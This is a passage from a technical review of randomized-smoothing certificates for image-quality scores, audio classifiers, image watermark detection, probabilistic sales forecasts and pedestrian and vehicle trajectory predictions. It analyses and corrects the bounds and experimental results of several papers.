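These experiments also show how loose the certificates are, because a search over one parameter can be almost exhaustive. *COMMIT* tried angles 0.01 degrees apart and recorded the worst result. For detection under rotation, the search and the certificate often agreed exactly, but the certificates for box placement were looser. With turns of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed CLOCs kept an IoU above 0.5 in 98 per cent of scenes, but only 53 per cent were certified. With turns of up to 10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv did so in every scene, but none were certified.

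### Photo quality with noise on the pixels

Image-quality models rate a photograph as a person would. Developers of image-processing software use the scores to compare products, so a dishonest developer could alter an image to raise its score without making it look better. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) certified the scores of five such models with median smoothing. A quality score is a single number, so the percentile bound applies directly.

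They used 2,000 noisy copies in two settings. The weak setting (σ = 0.12, ε = 0.06) bounds the median between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles. The strong setting (σ = 0.18, ε = 0.36, the same radius as in the COCO experiments) bounds it between the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles.

They placed a denoiser before the model and trained it to restore the original pixels, keep the model's score close to its score for the clean photo, and rank photos in the same order as human raters. The table shows the average results on KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 photos.

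| Method | Loss of rank correlation, weak / strong | Width of certified interval, weak / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.254 / 0.384 | 1.3% / 5.3% of the score range |
| With an ordinary denoiser | 0.102 / 0.143 | 1.5% / 6.8% |
| With the specially trained denoiser | 0.061 / 0.085 | 1.0% / 4.3% |

On the other two collections, median smoothing without a denoiser gave the narrowest intervals in the strong setting, though it also lost the most correlation. Shumitskaya and colleagues note that smoothing alone reduces the spread of the scores. A narrow interval is less informative when the scores lie close together.

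A benchmark can use the interval even if it receives only the altered photo. If the original is within the radius of that photo, the original's smoothed score must lie between the limits computed from the altered one. So if one entry's lower limit is above another's upper limit, no attack within the radius can have reversed their order.

The paper also includes a lemma on how many pairs of photos smoothing can reorder. If smoothing moves no score by more than Δ, the lemma counts only pairs whose original scores differ by at most Δ. That cutoff should be 2Δ, because one score can rise while the other falls. With Δ = 1, scores of 50 and 51.5 can become 51 and 50.5.

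In a test on 100 photos, an attack of size 0.36 raised the undefended models' scores by an average of 5.0 per cent of the range. With the specially trained denoiser, the same altered photos raised the smoothed models' scores by 0.14 per cent, and the certified limit was 2.1 per cent. But the attack targeted the undefended models, so one designed for the smoothed models might change their scores more.

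The defence increased processing time about 300-fold, even with seven high-end graphics processors. The denoisers also transferred poorly to new photo collections. On 500 photos from a collection not used in training, rank correlation fell by 0.07 to 0.13 with a denoiser trained on one collection, and by 0.04 with a denoiser trained on three collections.

### Photo quality with noise on the features

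*FS-IQA* avoids most of this computation by adding the noise to 512 features instead of the pixels. The feature radius is the largest change to the features that the certificate covers. Shumitskaya and colleagues set it equal to the noise level σ_f, so the limits are always the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles.

To convert this into a radius for the image, they use the Jacobian J, which lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. Its spectral norm, ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which a very small change to the image can grow on its way to the features. If the features responded linearly, an image change of size ε_x would move them by at most ‖J‖·ε_x. Setting this equal to σ_f gives

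ε_x = σ_f/‖J‖.

With σ_f = 0.25, the image radius is 0.125 if ‖J‖ is 2, and 0.5 if ‖J‖ is 0.5. The radius therefore varies from photo to photo. An operator who needs the same radius ε for every photo could set the feature radius to ‖J‖·ε instead and choose the percentiles to match.

This estimate can be far too large if the slope grows away from the photo. Suppose one feature changes by 0.01t + t² when the image moves a distance t in some direction. The slope at the photo is 0.01, so for σ_f = 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 10, but the feature changes by 0.1 within a distance of only 0.31. A proof would need the steepest slope anywhere within the radius. The method abstains when ‖J‖ is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5 per cent of photos, but the slope in this example is ten times that threshold.

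For models that compare a photo with a reference version, a smoothed score took 40 milliseconds to compute, compared with 6.4 seconds for ordinary median smoothing. With a certificate, it took 7.5 seconds. Shumitskaya and colleagues therefore suggest certifying sample images before deployment and using only the fast score afterwards, although this gives the later images no individual guarantee.

### Why radii in different spaces can't be compared

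The comparison tables in *FS-IQA* list pixel noise and feature noise under the same values of σ. But a σ of 0.25 on pixel values is a different quantity from 0.25 on features, so equal values don't imply equal protection. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* using two sound classifiers, one for spoken keywords in one-second clips and one for environmental sounds in five-second clips.

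At σ = 0.0025, both classifiers had a median certified radius of 0.007996. This is the largest radius that 10,000 unanimous runs can certify at 99.9 per cent confidence, so the match reflects the number of runs. A change of that size is 84 decibels quieter than the keyword clips and 91 decibels quieter than the environmental ones, so the keyword classifier tolerates a louder disturbance relative to its input. The whole gap comes from the clips' length, because a clip five times as long at the same average loudness has a norm √5 times as large, a difference of 7 decibels.

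Where the noise is added matters even more. Park and colleagues added it either to the sound wave or to its log-mel features, which record the energy in each frequency band over time. At σ = 0.02, the smoothed model correctly classified and certified 65.5 per cent of environmental sounds with noise on the wave and 68.4 per cent with noise on the features. A ball of feature changes doesn't correspond to any ball of changes to the wave, so the higher figure isn't evidence of better protection against altered recordings.

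Clipping the wave to between −1 and 1 after adding noise cut the certified share from 92 to 80 per cent for keywords and from 69 to 54 per cent for environmental sounds. Clipping moved the wave by more than 200 times the size of the noise. These figures imply that the recordings had a root-mean-square amplitude of about 1, so clipping cut off much of the sound. The set of attacks covered stays the same, as the paper's theory section correctly explains, although its results section describes the set as changing. As with a denoiser, the certificate still covers changes to the original input, but it applies to a model that includes the clipping step.

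To compare pixel noise with feature noise fairly, an operator would have to convert both radii to the same change in the image and compare the widths of the score intervals for that change. For *FS-IQA*, the comparison would still depend on the linear approximation.

### Detecting a watermark

Some companies hide a string of bits, called a watermark, in the images their AI systems generate. A decoder reads the bits from an image, and a detector reports a watermark if enough of them match the original string. An attacker may want to remove the watermark from a generated image or forge it in a real photograph. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* certifies detection against both attacks, even if the attacker knows the watermark and the decoder's parameters.

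The certified number is the bitwise accuracy, the share of decoded bits that match the watermark. The watermark has 30 bits and the threshold is 0.83, so detection requires at least 25 matching bits. Random bits would reach 25 matches about 0.016% of the time. The detector adds noise to 10,000 copies of the image, computes the bitwise accuracy of each, and compares the median with the threshold.

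The same pair of limits works for both questions. At σ = 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, they are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, before allowing for sampling error.

- Suppose a watermarked image has a lower limit of 27 correct bits. No change within the radius can take the median below 27, so no such attack can remove the watermark.
- Suppose an ordinary photograph has an upper limit of 18 correct bits. No change within the radius can raise the median to 25, so no such attack can forge the watermark.

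Lowering the threshold guarantees protection from removal for more watermarked images, but it leaves more ordinary photographs open to forgery.

In the paper's experiments, certifying the bitwise accuracy worked better than smoothing each bit separately by majority vote. For example, suppose every noisy copy has exactly three of its 30 bits wrong, and each bit is wrong in 10 per cent of the copies. The bitwise accuracy is always 0.9, so no attack of any size can move its median. Separate votes would read every bit correctly, but each bit's certificate would end at a radius of 0.128. Beyond that radius, the calculation would have to allow for an attack that flips every bit at once.

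The paper's instructions for computing the limits wrongly sort the accuracies from highest to lowest. The rank formulas require lowest to highest, so following the instructions literally would swap the upper and lower limits. The formulas also repeat the off-by-one error in Chiang and colleagues' rank condition, but this error has little effect with 10,000 runs.

The experiments used HiDDeN, an existing watermarking network, and 128-by-128-pixel images from three image generators. The test set for each generator had 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked images. Adding noise between the encoder and the decoder during training greatly improved the certificates against removal and slightly improved those against forgery, with almost no loss of visual quality.

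With 10,000 runs and 99.9 per cent confidence, the radius can't exceed 0.32, however well the decoder works. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this radius is an average change of about a third of a brightness level. Heavy JPEG compression changes an image by much more, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but smoothing still helped. As compression quality fell from 99 to 20, the smoothed detector missed almost no watermarks, while the original missed up to 25 per cent.

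The encoder also limits both radii. If the detector finds the watermark in every image within R₁ of the marked version and in no image within R₂ of the original, these two sets of images can't overlap, so the encoder must have changed the image by at least R₁ + R₂. A fainter watermark is harder to see, but it also reduces the largest R₁ + R₂ that can be guaranteed.

### Conditions for using the bound elsewhere

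Each noisy run must give one number that has the same meaning in every run, as with the slots for boxes. Bitwise accuracy does this by reducing 30 bits to one number. *COMMIT* takes the highest-scoring vehicle box, which could belong to a different car from run to run if the street has several cars.

The outputs must also have a meaningful numerical order. More correct bits are always better evidence of a watermark, but angles wrap around. If a car faces almost straight ahead, the detector might return 1 degree on half of the runs and 359 degrees on the other half. These directions are only 2 degrees apart, but the percentile limits would run from 1 to 359. The operator can avoid this by placing the break in the scale at a direction the car is unlikely to face, such as 180 degrees.

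Finally, the base model must stay accurate under noise. All four of *COMMIT*'s detectors found every vehicle when it was not turned or moved. With turns of up to 10 degrees, the LiDAR detector SECOND kept its confidence above 0.8 in 19 per cent of scenes without smoothing, but in none with smoothing. The smoothed detector still placed the box well in every scene, so the noise made only the confidence score unusable.

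## Certifying probabilistic forecasts and predicted trajectories

A probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution instead of a single number. A shop's forecast for tomorrow's bread sales might have a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 15. If the shop wants to run out on only one day in ten, it orders the 90th percentile, 119 loaves. An attack could change that order by altering the spread without moving the median, so a certificate has to limit how far the whole distribution can move.

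*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park et al., 2022) extended randomized smoothing to probabilistic forecasts. The input is a series of past values, such as daily sales, and the attacker changes some of them.

### Measuring how far a forecast moves

Yoon and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, which is the average gap between the percentiles of two forecasts:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du,

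where F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the two forecasts' percentiles at level u. If an attack raises the mean from 100 to 110 loaves without changing the spread, every percentile moves by 10 and the distance is 10. If it keeps the mean at 100 but raises the standard deviation of a normal forecast from 15 to 20, the median stays the same, the outer percentiles move apart, and the average gap is 4.

The distance also limits the effect on decisions. If the shop's costs change by at most £2 for each one-loaf change in demand, an attack that moves the forecast by a distance of 10 changes the expected cost by at most £20.

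Because W₁ is an average, it can hide a large change in the tail. Moving one hundredth of the probability by 400 loaves gives a distance of 4. Yoon and colleagues' definition of robustness also limits W₁ for each future day separately. Suppose a forecast has two equally likely futures, one with high sales on both of the next two days and one with low sales on both. An attack could change this to high sales on exactly one of the two days, with either day equally likely. Each day's distribution would be unchanged, so both distances would be zero, but the forecast two-day total would always be intermediate instead of either high or low.

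### Pooling the forecast paths

The smoothing algorithm works with any forecaster that can draw sample paths, where a path is one possible value for each future day.

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every past value.
2. Run the forecaster on the noisy series and draw one path.
3. Repeat both steps n times with fresh noise.
4. Report the n paths together as the smoothed forecast.

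The algorithm pools the paths without averaging them. If half of the noisy copies lead to a forecast near 80 loaves and half to one near 120, the smoothed forecast keeps both possibilities. These forecasters often draw 100 paths anyway, so smoothing need not increase the number of paths, but the model must now process the past series separately for each one.

Pooling makes the forecast wider. If the forecast for every noisy copy has a standard deviation of 12 loaves, and the noise moves the centre of the forecast with a standard deviation of 9 loaves, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15 loaves. A shop that used the smoothed forecast would order more spare bread even without an attack.

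### The local rate of change

Let G(r) be the probability that the smoothed forecast is at or below r. Yoon and colleagues proved that for very small attacks, W₁ grows by at most

(1/σ)·∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

per unit of attack size, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all values of r.

The result comes from applying the probability bound at every threshold r, because W₁ also equals the area between the two forecasts' distribution functions. At each threshold, an attack of size ‖δ‖ can raise G(r) to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r)) + ‖δ‖/σ). For a tiny attack, the increase is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r)))/σ per unit of size, and the same limit holds for a decrease. Summing these limits over all thresholds gives the integral. Thresholds near the median contribute most, because φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) is 0.40 where G(r) is 50 per cent and 0.03 where it is 99 per cent.

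If the smoothed forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then Φ⁻¹(G(r)) is (r − m)/s. The integral of φ((r − m)/s) over r is s, so the rate is s/σ. With s = 15 and σ = 20, an attack moves the forecast by at most 0.75 loaves per unit of attack size.

The normal forecast is also the worst case for a given standard deviation, although the paper does not mention this. Integration by parts turns the integral into the covariance between a standard normal variable and the forecast value at the same percentile level. This covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is s. An operator can therefore use s/σ as a safe local rate for any forecast with finite variance.

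The forecaster's own uncertainty loosens the bound. Suppose the forecast's centre is a weighted sum of the past values, w·x, with ‖w‖ = 0.45. If σ = 20, the noise moves the centre with a standard deviation of 9, as in the example above. An attack can move this forecast by only 0.45 per unit of input change, but the bound is 0.75 because it must also hold for a base model whose spread comes entirely from the input. Doubling σ lowers the bound to 0.54 but raises the forecast's standard deviation from 15 to 21.6 loaves.

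### The tail condition

The integral must be finite, which rules out forecasts with very heavy tails. Yoon and colleagues show that it is finite if, for every input, the probability that the forecast exceeds r in absolute value stays below some function of r with a finite total area. Any forecaster with a bounded mean and variance meets this condition, because the probability then falls at least as fast as 1/r². The outputs can be unbounded, so the operator doesn't have to clip them. Normal and negative binomial forecasts qualify if their parameters are bounded, as do Student's t forecasts with more than two degrees of freedom.

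The bounds on the mean and variance must hold for every input. A forecaster that predicts the average of past values does not meet this requirement because its mean has no upper limit, though its local rate at a given input can still be finite.

Under the tail condition, Yoon and colleagues also prove that W₁ is at most C·‖δ‖ for attacks of any size, but the constant C in their proof is too large to use. Suppose the forecast's mean is at most 100 in absolute value, its standard deviation is at most 15, and the input has 96 past values. With σ = 20, their construction gives C ≈ 5,000, compared with a local rate of 0.75. A better choice of the tail function lowers C only to about 100.

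### Certifying a change of a given size

The percentile lemma gives a tighter bound for attacks of a given size. The derivation below is not in Yoon and colleagues' paper.

The lemma still applies when the base model is random, because the bound on probabilities also covers graded outputs. For an attack smaller than ε, every percentile of the smoothed forecast therefore stays between two other percentiles of the forecast at x. Let Q(u) be the smoothed forecast's percentile at level u, and let u⁻ and u⁺ be the lower and upper percentile levels for u. Then

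W₁ ≤ ∫₀¹ max( Q(u⁺) − Q(u), Q(u) − Q(u⁻) ) du.

For a normal forecast, both gaps are s·ε/σ at every level, so W₁ is at most s·ε/σ. This matches the local rate but holds for any ε. The bound is finite whenever the forecast at x has finite variance, so the operator needs no assumption about other inputs.

If the shop uses σ = 20 and the attack is limited to ε = 10, enough to change each of 96 past sales figures by about one loaf, then W₁ is at most 7.5. The 90th percentile, which determines the order, stays between the 78th and 96th percentiles of the forecast at x, or between 112 and 127 loaves.

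Estimating the W₁ bound from samples is harder because the integral includes the most extreme percentiles, for which a finite sample gives no upper limit unless the operator knows a range or a tail function. Certifying selected percentiles avoids this problem. At ε/σ = 0.5 and 99.9 per cent confidence, 100 paths give finite upper limits only up to the 84th percentile, and the shop would need at least 182 paths to certify its 90th.

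The operator can also compute any single number from each path, such as total sales over the week, and certify the percentiles of that number. This accounts for the dependence between days that the separate distances leave out.

### The DeepAR experiments

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a neural network that predicts a distribution for the next value, draws a sample from it, and feeds the sample back in to predict the value after that. They also trained some of the models on noisy series. The next table shows errors at the last forecast step as a percentage of the true values. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the error under an attack of relative size 1, which could change each value in a series of 96 by about 10 per cent.

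| Data | No defence | Smoothing | Training on noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 3.6 / 21.0 | 4.3 / 19.2 | 2.2 / 11.7 | 2.3 / 9.9 |
| M4 (mixed daily series) | 6.2 / 37.6 | 6.5 / 32.7 | 5.6 / 21.9 | 5.5 / 19.4 |
| Road traffic | 18.3 / 43.5 | 22.9 / 38.9 | 17.9 / 37.8 | 21.3 / 34.8 |
| Electricity use | 9.3 / 40.3 | 9.3 / 40.1 | 8.6 / 30.6 | 8.6 / 30.7 |

Training on noisy data helped more than smoothing on all four datasets, and it slightly improved accuracy when there was no attack. Smoothing had almost no effect on the electricity data, where Yoon and colleagues used less noise (σ = 0.1 instead of 0.5). Smoothing helped more under the largest attacks. At a relative attack size of 1.4, the M4 model trained on noisy data had an error of 49.3 per cent, worse than the undefended model's 44.2 per cent. Adding smoothing reduced the error to 41.5 per cent.

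These figures are errors measured under one kind of attack, so they are not certificates. Yoon and colleagues report neither the value of their bound nor the W₁ distance between forecasts with and without the attack. A certificate for the attacks in the table would have been weak. With σ = 0.5 and an attack of size ε = 1, ε/σ is 2, so the certificate would guarantee only that the median stays between the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. The 100 paths they drew are too few to estimate either percentile with 99.9 per cent confidence.

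The noise in these tests was also proportional to each past value, so an attacker who changes a value also changes the amount of noise it receives. Yoon and colleagues say their theory covers this after rescaling the input, but the proof requires the same noise for the original and the attacked series. If all the values are positive, adding constant-variance Gaussian noise to their logarithms avoids the problem. Yoon and colleagues note that their theorems also hold for such reversible transformations of the input. The certificate then covers relative changes. A radius of 0.5 on the logarithms would cover an attack that multiplies one value by 1.65, or each of 96 values by 1.05.

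### A corrupted new observation

In their second setting, the past series is correct but a new observation is wrong. Suppose a shop has forecast its sales for the coming week, and someone then enters Monday's sales with an extra zero. The forecasts for Tuesday onwards should not change much. Yoon and colleagues measure the size of this attack as the distance between the new observations and the values the model had predicted for those days.

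The algorithm leaves the original series unchanged and adds noise only to later values. To forecast a given day, it fills in the days between the end of the original series and that day, using new observations where they exist and the model's own mean forecasts elsewhere. It adds noise to these values n times, draws one forecast each time, and passes the average forecast to the next step.

Yoon and colleagues prove that each later forecast changes by at most a constant times the size of the attack, but the constant can grow quickly with the forecast horizon. If each step can pass on half of the total change in its inputs, their formula limits the change in the 24th forecast to about 5,600 times the size of the attack. Their proof adds the changes at successive steps directly. Since they measure the total as a Euclidean distance, adding the squares of these changes is enough and reduces the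 factor to 6.5.

The algorithm also affects how uncertain later forecasts look. An ordinary DeepAR forecast widens with each step because every path continues from its own sampled values, whereas each step of the smoothed forecast starts from an average. Suppose each day's value equals the previous day's plus a random change with a standard deviation of 2. After nine days, ordinary paths have a standard deviation of 6. With σ = 1, the smoothed forecast has a standard deviation of 2.2 on every day from the second on. Yoon and colleagues compared only average forecasts, which don't show this difference.

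They tested the method by multiplying one new observation by factors from 0.1 to 10 and measuring how much the later forecasts changed.

| Data | Observation | No defence | Smoothing | Training on noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | Correct | 0.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Exchange rates | Doubled | 15.0% | 10.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Electricity use | Correct | 1.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
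| Electricity use | Doubled | 8.8% | 8.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Training on noise again had the larger effect, and smoothing made the forecasts less consistent when the observation was correct. Yoon and colleagues again give no certificates. A stable forecast isn't always desirable here either. If sales really doubled on Monday, Tuesday's forecast should probably rise, but a smoothed forecaster can't distinguish a real change from a typing error.

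### Attacks through related series

Many forecasting models predict several series together, which lets an attacker change one forecast by altering another series. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park et al., 2022) gives the example of an investor who trades other companies' shares to distort a model's forecast for a target company.

Liu and colleagues attacked DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR for related series, on the electricity use of ten customers. The attacks targeted the last forecast for the first customer by altering only the other customers' data. They measured the error over nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. Altering one of the nine other series increased this error by 20 per cent, and altering five doubled it. A second attack, which chose the series to alter at random from a learned distribution, more than tripled the error when it altered five.

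They also proved a guarantee for the smoothed forecast. For d series, the probability that all of them stay at or below any given set of thresholds changes by at most √d·‖δ‖/σ. Unlike Yoon and colleagues' local rate, this holds for attacks of any size, but it is very loose. With ten series, the limit exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative once the attack is larger than about 0.32σ.

The ordinary bound on probabilities applies to the same event and limits the change to 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1, which does not depend on the number of series. At ‖δ‖ = 0.1σ, this is 4 percentage points, compared with 32 from Liu and colleagues' formula. Their proof also counts d noise values, although the noise covers every time step of every series. Their theorem is still true because the ordinary bound, which is tighter, implies it.

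The experiments are far outside the range of either bound. Each altered value could change by up to half the largest value in the past data. If an attack changed all 96 values of a single series by this maximum, its ℓ2 size ε would be 4.9 times that largest value. The noise level σ was a tenth of each value, so ε/σ would be at least 49.

Smoothing gave mixed results against these attacks. Liu and colleagues smoothed a model they had trained with noise, so the fair comparison is with that model before smoothing. On the electricity data, with five series altered by the first attack, the error was about 0.56 with or without smoothing, compared with 0.58 for the undefended model. On daily visits to Wikipedia pages, with nine series altered by the second attack, smoothing reduced the error from 0.51 to 0.27. A third defence, which trained the forecaster against a simulated attacker, often did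 best when many series were altered, but it has no certificate.

### Limits on a pedestrian's path

A car that predicts where people will walk can use the percentile bounds directly, because they enclose the area a person could appear to be heading for under any attack within the radius. Bahari and colleagues certified three models that take a person's last 9 positions and predict the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. Their radius of 0.1 metres applied to the whole observed track, so an attack could move one position by 10 centimetres or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each.

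The mean certificate depends on the output range, which helps explain why the median gave narrower limits in their tests. Suppose a coordinate can range over 20 metres and ε/σ is 0.25. If the mean is in the middle of the range, its certificate allows about 2 metres of movement either way. The median stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is about 13 centimetres either way if the outputs are normal with a standard deviation of half a metre.

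A denoiser narrowed the limits further. Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a standard method for removing noise from signals, which reduced the noise from 0.24 metres to 0.16. They compared settings in which EqMotion, their main test model, had the same average error of 1.2 metres in the final position. The limits extended 0.78 metres from the prediction with the filter and 1.20 metres without it.

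The next table shows results for all three models with median smoothing. The certified error is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point within the limits. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the predicted path hits another person and the share in which another person is anywhere within the limits.

| Model | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified final error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
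|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly here, unlike in object detection. The most accurate model had the largest certified error, so accuracy was a poor indicator of robustness. The certified collision rates are pessimistic because they count every point within the limits as reachable by the prediction, and the limits treat each coordinate and time step separately.

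Sampling error weakens these results, because Bahari and colleagues used 100 runs and their algorithm does not allow for it. At their lowest noise level, 0.08 metres, the upper limit is the 89.4th percentile. To be 99.9 per cent confident that the reported value is at least as high as this percentile, an operator would have to report the second-largest of the 100 outputs. For normal outputs, this would widen the limits from 1.25 to about 2.1 standard deviations either side of the mean.

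These certificates cover changes to one person's track. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to every track to cover changes to the whole scene, EqMotion's limits grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. A prediction using 100 runs took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a moving car. Repeated runs take less computation for tracks than for images because tracks are much smaller inputs.

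### Smoothing as a defence for car trajectories

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested whether mean smoothing helps against realistic attacks on predictions of car trajectories. They believed they were the first to apply smoothing to trajectory prediction, apparently unaware of Bahari and colleagues' work. In these attacks, another driver slightly alters their own movement, within what a car can physically do, to mislead the prediction.

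They tried two kinds of noise. The first shifts each observed position independently, which can produce jagged tracks that no car could follow. The second changes the car's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and recalculates the track from them. They averaged 20 runs for each prediction. The next table shows average errors in metres, with no attack and under an attack limited to 1 metre, at the lowest noise level (0.25 metres) and without retraining.

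| Model and scene | No smoothing | Noise on positions | Noise on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 / 2.06 | 0.47 / 2.02 | 0.64 / 2.56 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 / 2.95 | 1.42 / 2.72 | 1.16 / 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 / 6.34 | 0.34 / 2.71 | 0.53 / 4.88 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 / 0.75 | 1.50 / 1.64 | 0.49 / 0.57 |

For each model, one kind of noise reduced the error under attack in both scenes, but which kind depended on the model. Without an attack, position noise, the worse kind for ADAPT, nearly tripled its error at roundabouts. Trajectron++'s error there also nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.34 metres, even with the better kind of noise, although Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy without an attack by a little at most. Retraining Trajectron++ on control noise reduced its error at roundabouts under attack to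 1.10 metres.

Schumann and colleagues computed no certificates and left them to future work. With only 20 runs, even median smoothing could certify a radius of at most 0.55σ at 99.9 per cent confidence, or 0.14 metres for the whole track at this noise level. Noise on the controls would also give a different guarantee, covering small changes to the controls. An attacker who tampers with the sensor data could report a track that no car can drive, which this guarantee might not cover.

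Averaging also changes what the forecast means. The base model draws several possible paths per run, and the smoothed model averages the corresponding paths over the 20 runs. If the paths are independent random draws, this pulls them towards the average path and reduces their spread by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The measured error can then fall even if robustness doesn't improve, because the average of several paths is never farther from the true path than the individual paths are on average. Pooling the paths, as Yoon and colleagues do, would keep the spread.

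### Forecasts with several distinct futures

If an oncoming car may either turn across the junction or wait, the average of the predicted paths shows it stopping halfway across. With three or more possible futures, the median path can also be one that few runs predicted.

Bahari and colleagues handle this by having the model make 20 predictions for each noisy copy and keeping the one closest to the true path. This reduced EqMotion's final error from 1.13 to 0.39 metres and its limits from 0.99 to 0.51 metres. The certificate is useful for testing, where the true path is known, but this selection can't be made in a car on the road because the true path isn't known yet.

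Figueiredo and colleagues proposed clustered α-smoothing in August 2026. It takes a trimmed mean within each cluster of runs and picks one of these means at random, so it does not require the true path.

For the certificate, the operator marks a region of acceptable outputs within each cluster. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the final prediction falls in one of these regions. If s of the N runs land in a cluster, the method picks that cluster with probability s/N. The cluster's trimmed mean is certain to be in its region if at most αs of those runs lie outside the region. The theorem adds up these probabilities over all values of s and all clusters, assuming the worst division of the runs that an attack could cause.

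Suppose 60 per cent of the runs predict waiting, 40 per cent predict turning, and each region contains 95 per cent of its cluster's runs. Suppose also that the number of runs is unlimited and α is close to one half. At ε/σ = 0.25, an attack could shift the share predicting turning to anywhere from 31 to 50 per cent, but the prediction is practically certain to fall in one of the two regions. At ε/σ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability of this drops to 23 per cent.

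This drop occurs because the theorem combines its limits as if one attack could both raise the "wait" cluster to 77 per cent of the runs and leave only 37 per cent in its region. More than half of the cluster would then lie outside the region, and only the 23 per cent of runs in the "turn" cluster would still count. But only 3 per cent of the runs were in the "wait" cluster and outside its region before the attack, and the bound on probabilities shows that an attack of this size can raise that share to at most 8.4 per cent. Using this limit for both clusters would keep the guarantee close to certainty.

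The theorem also assumes that the cluster boundaries are the same for the original and the attacked input. The proof would fail if the operator recomputed them for each input, just as it fails when the clipping range is computed from the input.

Figueiredo and colleagues report that, in a driving simulator, their forecasts were on average 27 per cent closer to the true distribution, in Wasserstein distance, than those from ordinary α-smoothing. For a small drone that can fly around an obstacle on either side, the method reduced collisions by 90 per cent compared with earlier smoothing.

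A planner that only needs the probability of one event can avoid clustering. The operator calculates the share of pooled paths in which the oncoming car crosses the junction within, say, three seconds, and applies the probability bound to it. If the share is 40 per cent and ε/σ is 0.5, an attack could make it appear as low as 23 per cent or as high as 60 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.
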